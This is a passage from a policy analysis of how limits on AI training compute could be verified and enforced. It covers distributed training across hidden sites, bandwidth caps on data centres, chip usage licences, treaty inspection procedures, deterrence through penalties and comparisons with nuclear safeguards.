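Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed "every existing or proposed compute threshold" and produce models as capable as frontier models. The table supports a narrower claim. It stops at 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which two of the proposals compared earlier would ban training. Even the most expensive network has an effective compute of only 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-5. Rahman considers χ too pessimistic for models that are slightly too small, but here the developer would train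 the model on about 50 times the ideal compute for its size.

The result for 10^24 FLOP is more worrying. A run of that size needs only two sites, and the simulated network would cross the threshold after about 19 months. Rahman adds that the conclusion would also hold for six-month runs. That may be true for a developer with more hardware, but the cheapest networks in the table take two years or not much less, so shorter runs would cost several times as much.

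The larger estimates are uncertain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies. The simulator also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training data and that every site finishes its work on time. But future methods could be better than those Rahman modelled.

The inefficiency that makes hidden training expensive also makes it easier to find, because the training has to be spread over more sites. Parshall's calculation of random inspections assumed that a 10^26 FLOP run would need 131 small sites. With Rahman's figure of 4,706 sites, inspectors would need about 75 visits a year, instead of 2,650, for a 95% chance of finding one. For a 10^25 FLOP run, they would still need nearly 10,000 visits a year.

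Rahman recommends chip registries with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. He expects most of these to work better against companies than against states. The definition of a monitored cluster should also include memory, because a site can stay below the speed limit while holding more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. A limit of 1,280 GB would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP model by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for the same quality.

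### Whether a strict cap would still work

Rahman rejects caps on internet speed as a way to stop hidden sites. There are too many broadband customers to audit, and slowing everyone's connection would be politically unacceptable. But a cap inside declared data centres would affect only their operators, and Rahman's figures suggest that a strict one could be effective. As the speed of each site's connection falls, the estimated cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP rises steeply:

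| Connection speed | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | $13 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | $31 million |
| 30 Mbit/s | $119 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | $2.8 billion |

Scher and Thiergart's cap is a tenth of the last of these speeds. The comparison is only rough because their groups contain 128 chips, so they could hold larger models and would need fewer exchanges with other groups.

O'Gara and colleagues are less hopeful. They expect improvements in decentralised training to weaken limits on cluster connections more than they weaken usage licences or location checks, which do not depend on how chips communicate. Kryś and colleagues also think some kinds of fast link may become much less important, but add that low-communication training does not reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Ansari counts distributed training among the main threats to compute-based governance as a whole. Scher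 and Thiergart think the gap between training traffic and text traffic is unlikely to close, but accept that regulators would have to keep adjusting the cap.

Faster inference may be as much of a problem as better training methods, because it raises the lowest cap that an operator can work with. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 recent chips serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, could need about 1.4 MB/s. That is more than the cap they propose and 11 times the cap Scher and Thiergart propose. Training the same model with a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic would need about 13 MB/s. A cap loose enough for the inference would therefore slow this training only about ninefold, well short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted. Compressing text more tightly would allow a lower cap, which would slow training more.

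Governments have little experience with such limits. US export controls once used the speed of a chip's connections as one test of whether to restrict it, but an October 2023 rule removed that test, according to Mondaq (2023). *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests fixed sets of chips as one of several features that could qualify a chip for an export security certificate.

### Legitimate work and reinforcement learning

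A cap would also slow permitted work that needs fast links, such as weather models and other large simulations, which exchange data between chips as they run. Neither Scher and Thiergart nor Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested how much a cap would affect these simulations. Sastry and colleagues warn of such side effects and say that finding the best limit will take more research. AI companies also use many of their chips for experiments, whose traffic may not resemble that of ordinary training or inference.

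Inference is harder if the groups are too small. Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on a server with eight H100s in its usual 16-bit format, and large models run more efficiently on more chips. Groups of 128 chips would be enough for Llama, but a future model that needed 200 would run very slowly. Image generation would be difficult in a group of any size, because it peaked at 700 KB/s in the prototype, more than five times Scher and Thiergart's cap. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting many groups to text and giving extra oversight to those that produce images or video. Operators would probably accept this more easily than a ban on image models, but it would require some of the inspection that the cap was meant to avoid.

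Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference here too, because a group of chips can generate attempts at a task without communicating with other groups. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if training came to consist mainly of generating such attempts, limits on the connections between chips might not slow it much.

The groups that generate attempts need updated weights from time to time, and a full set is too large to send under the cap, so an operator would have to load the weights during the periods of fast access. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that all weights first pass through a server the verifier trusts, which would confirm that the model is approved. If the operator had declared that it was serving a single model, weights that changed every few days would be a reason to investigate. But some training methods change only a small fraction of the weights,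 so their updates are much smaller. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither these methods nor reinforcement learning.

A network tap would give the verifier more information, because it copies the traffic itself for checking against the declared work. It could reveal repeated updates small enough to pass through the cap, but the operator would have to trust the verifier with much more sensitive data. Taps also need more development. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unresolved questions about splitting the optical signals between chips without weakening them too much, and about manufacturing taps that can handle so much traffic.

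## Who would control the limits and respond to violations

Anyone who can read a network tap or withhold a usage licence has power over the operator. Someone also has to set the limit and decide whether an operator has broken it. Al Ramiah and colleagues divide these jobs into governance, enforcement and verification, and compare them with taxation, where lawmakers define taxable income, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors later check the accounts. One country can give the jobs to different bodies, but rival states find this harder because no court has authority over them.

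### A national regulator, two rivals or an international agency

| | National regulator | Two rival states | International agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The country's lawmakers or the regulator | Both governments, by agreement | Member states, on the agency's advice |
| Who sees the data | The regulator | Each side's inspectors and intelligence services | The agency's staff |
| Who can stop the work | The regulator, backed by courts and police | The government where the chips are | The government where the chips are, at the agency's request |
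| Who decides on a breach | The regulator, then the courts | Each government for itself | The agency's governing board |
| Main weakness | Other countries have to trust it | No neutral judge | No force of its own |

A national regulator has the strongest powers over a company, but it cannot reassure a foreign government that suspects the regulator's government of cheating. An international body could check whether each country has written the agreed rules into law, as happens in civil aviation and shipping. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this indirect verification in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They expect the government under inspection to prefer it, because its own regulator would protect its secrets. The other side would probably prefer to send inspectors, who bring back more reliable information.

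Two rivals can also verify each other's compliance without an agency, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Harack and colleagues think an institution becomes more useful when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines an agency with mutual checking between governments. It creates an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. The council appoints the head of a technical body, sets its budget and approves special inspections. Council decisions need the consent of every member, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body collects the chip registers, declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, and passes everything unfiltered to the United States and China, which also do their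 own verification. Other countries can join the treaty, but they can vote only if they join the council. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

This structure reflects who has the chips, and neither power has to fear being outvoted. But each can also block action against itself.

### From an alarm to a penalty

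Suppose a whistleblower tells American officials that an undeclared building in China holds 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that they have just begun to train a model. Under the draft, the case could go as follows:

1. The United States sends China a query and informs the council. China has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
2. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the United States asks the council for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Once the council agrees, China has 24 hours to open the building. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave.
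3. If the two sides dispute the findings, the council can ask the technical body for more evidence. It then decides whether China broke the agreement.
4. China has to halt the run as soon as it learns that the run exceeds the limit.
5. The council can require extra monitoring, make China give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by cyberattack and, as a last resort, military strikes.

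Even if the council agreed to the inspection at once, six days would pass between the query and the visit. At 40% of peak speed, the chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in three days and twice that before the inspectors arrived. The query would also give the operator time to copy the model and move the chips. The United States could skip the query and request an inspection, which would cut the wait to about a day. Another solution would be to require China to cut the building's power during the dispute and compensate the owner if the suspicion proved wrong.

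The need for consent is a bigger problem than the delay. As a member of the council, China could refuse the inspection or vote against a finding that it had cheated. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

China might well cooperate if a company had built the site in secret. If the Chinese government was responsible, the United States would have to rely on its own measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. The draft also lets a country take Protective Actions without the council's prior approval if it has credible evidence, and asks other parties not to retaliate. The council reviews such actions afterwards, and the United States could then use its own veto. The procedure would therefore work better against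 third countries, which have no veto, than between the United States and China, the two powers that are most important to restrain.

The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. That may be enough to follow up good tips, but it is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of random visits that Parshall calculated would be needed to find small hidden sites. Each government would have to do most of that searching on its own territory.

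### When a penalty deters

In the simplest model, a penalty deters a rational cheat if:

probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a forbidden model would be worth $2 billion to a developer, and the penalty is $3 billion. Cheating is then profitable on average if the chance of detection is below about 67%. The expected penalty is $1.5 billion at a 50% chance of detection and rises to $2.4 billion, more than the model is worth, at 80%.

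This condition assumes that the developer keeps the gain from the model even after the verifier finds out. If the verifier stops the run in time, the developer loses that gain too, and the chance of detection has to exceed gain / (gain + penalty), as in Parshall's model. In this example that is only 40%. A verifier that responds after training has finished needs the higher figure, because it cannot be sure of recovering every copy of the model.

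Detection also has to lead to punishment. If vetoes blocked half of all cases, the expected penalty at 80% detection would fall to $1.2 billion, and cheating would be profitable again. The law may also cap the penalty. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. Such a company would profit from a breach worth $2 billion even if detection were certain, unless the European Commission also kept the model off the market.

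Deterrence fails if a government expects a decisive gain from breaking the limits. If it valued a secret model at $1 trillion and had an 80% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $1.25 trillion to deter it. The government might also expect the finished model to give it enough military advantage to avoid any penalty. Scher and colleagues consider such gains illusory because they expect superintelligence built with methods similar to today's to kill everyone, including its makers, but a government that disagreed would act on its own estimate of the gain.

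Harack and colleagues treat compliance as a repeated game. States that expect to deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating in the next round, so cooperation can last if each quickly sees what the other has done. This favours frequent checks and fast responses. The threat of later punishment offers little protection against a breach so valuable that the cheating state no longer cares about the next round.

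### Who signs the licences

With usage licences, whoever holds the signing key can stop the chips. Harack and colleagues compare three arrangements. If the operator's government holds the key and the other side watches every licence it issues, the government can leave the agreement and keep its chips running. If the other side holds the key, the government loses the use of the chips if it leaves, but the other side can threaten a shutdown over an unrelated dispute. The third arrangement uses cryptography to split signing power among several parties, so that none can issue a licence alone.

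Requiring more signatures makes it harder to forge a licence but easier to shut chips down. Licensed chips stop unless their licence is renewed, so anyone whose signature is compulsory can stop them by refusing to sign. Suppose five parties hold one key each, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of losing its key or refusing to use it. If all five must sign, the chips have a 23% chance of stopping each year. If any three signatures are enough, the chance is about 0.1%. A thief with a 5% chance of stealing each key would also have about a 0.1% chance of getting the three needed to forge a licence. The real risks would be higher if allied governments refused together or if all the keys were stored in the same flawed device.

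Two rivals cannot solve this problem on their own. Requiring both signatures would let each stop the other's chips, while requiring only one would let each license itself without limit. A rule requiring three of five signatures would need neutral countries that both powers trust, and either power might be outvoted. Harack and colleagues think rivals might accept being vulnerable to each other, as they have with nuclear weapons. This would be hard for China to accept while American companies design the most powerful chips.

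### Objections to remote control

China has already objected to the possibility of foreign control. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company sold to Chinese customers. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of back doors and, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), to submit proof.

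Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would give "anyone a remote way to access or control them", as Fortune (2025) reported. If so, a proposal in Washington was enough to make China suspicious of chips that lacked the feature.

Nvidia also opposes such features in principle. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argues that they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would create single points of failure. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with keys that gave the government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' trust. Nvidia adds that its processors run MRI scanners and air-traffic radar, where a shutdown could endanger people.

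Nvidia's objection to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent does not apply to usage licences, because the owner of a licensed chip would know about the licence and load it. Its argument about single points of failure does apply, since someone could steal or destroy the signing key. Dividing the key reduces both risks but would not protect against a design flaw shared by every chip. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since foreign customers may avoid chips that another government can turn off.

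Open designs would partly address fears of hidden access. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that countries could review an existing security design together or develop a new one jointly. Alternatively, two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors gave different outputs. This would prevent either bloc from secretly approving forbidden work, but either could still cause a hostile shutdown by making its own processor disagree.

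A factory could also build devices that differ from the published design. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that several countries oversee production and examine about one in every thousand finished devices. If a factory altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

Harack and colleagues see more promise in monitoring equipment placed outside the AI chip. Older and simpler factories could make it, and both sides could inspect it. They think a focused effort might produce such equipment within months. Equipment that only records traffic also would not let anyone shut the chips off.

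### Secrets, surveillance and mistaken shutdowns

Governments have resisted inspections for fear of what else the inspectors might learn. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because they might expose Iraq's security apparatus. They also say the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because effective inspections could reveal biotechnology companies' trade secrets.

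Harack and colleagues would put something like Shavit's trusted cluster in a data centre in a neutral country, under the joint control of both sides, to reveal as little as possible. If the cluster's software could not settle a case, a human assessor could examine some of the records there and send out a yes or no. Because the assessor would remember those records, they might have to accept a ban of several years on working for governments or leading AI companies. Each side might also keep the right to erase the centre's memory if someone attacked the centre. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, but acknowledge security problems that have no publicly known solution.

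Armed forces would also want to hide where their chips are. To allow this, Harack and colleagues sketch a data centre in a sealed shipping container. Both sides would inspect it, and the owner would then move it to a secret place, where it would keep sending monitoring data. They call this idea highly speculative, and the data might reveal the location.

Scher and colleagues concede that their draft agreement could help an authoritarian government, since it would centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training and track researchers. They reply that superintelligence controlled by a few people would concentrate power far more, and they suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. This reply will not persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is near. The objection applies much more strongly to the draft's ban on research, which involves interviewing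 scientists and monitoring their employment, than to its limits on training. A verifier can count chips and measure their power use without reading anyone's conversations with an AI system.

Limits that apply only to large clusters would exempt the processor in an MRI scanner, but a hospital that relied on an AI service in a large data centre could still lose that service in a shutdown. A verifier could reduce this risk by responding in stages, first stopping new training runs, then cutting the links between groups of chips while letting inference continue, and turning everything off only if those steps failed. Each stage would also give a dishonest operator more time, so in a data centre that could reach the limit within days, the stages would have to last hours.

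### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Many of these methods come from nuclear inspection. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues collected. Its inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material and visit sites to check them. Chip registers, data-centre inspections and tamper-evident enclosures would work in much the same way. There is also a precedent for permanent inspectors at commercial sites, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant.

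Computation is harder to account for than uranium. An inspector can weigh uranium again a month later, but if nobody records what a chip did in a given hour, there may be nothing left to check except the finished model. Seizing enriched uranium can undo a breach, but seizing a data centre does not recover copies of a model that have already left it.

Nuclear rules can also stay the same for much longer than AI rules. The IAEA has for decades treated 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, while the compute needed for a given AI ability falls by about two-thirds each year. Many companies use AI chips around the clock for lawful work, so false alarms would disrupt more businesses than they do in nuclear monitoring.

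A limit on training would also involve a different political bargain from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-armed states and puts most of the burden of inspection on the others. The limit would bind the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, so American and Soviet arms control is a closer comparison. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for a numerical limit. But that treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on stronger verification.

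Nuclear safeguards did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or North Korea, which withdrew from it. Scher and colleagues try to prevent a similar exit by requiring 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up its large clusters or make them inoperable. But a country that wanted to build a forbidden model would have a strong reason to ignore this requirement.

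The IAEA also depends on governments to act on what it finds. In Iran's case, governments used sanctions, a cyberattack reportedly carried out by the United States and Israel, and airstrikes in June 2025. Harack and colleagues add that, on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute.

### What governments had done by December 2026

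By early December 2026, no government had publicly adopted both a limit on the use of AI chips and an independent way to verify compliance. The EU had come closest, but its AI Act does not cap training and relies on developers' own compute figures. The United States had focused on who may buy or rent chips. Neither its November rule on remote access nor the Chip Security Act would limit how large a model an approved user may train. The United States and China had announced no agreement to inspect each other's data centres.

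Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. If that effort began in December 2026, states could probably verify such rules by the end of 2031. Some preparation needs no treaty. For example, Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep new AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that foreign inspectors could one day visit them.
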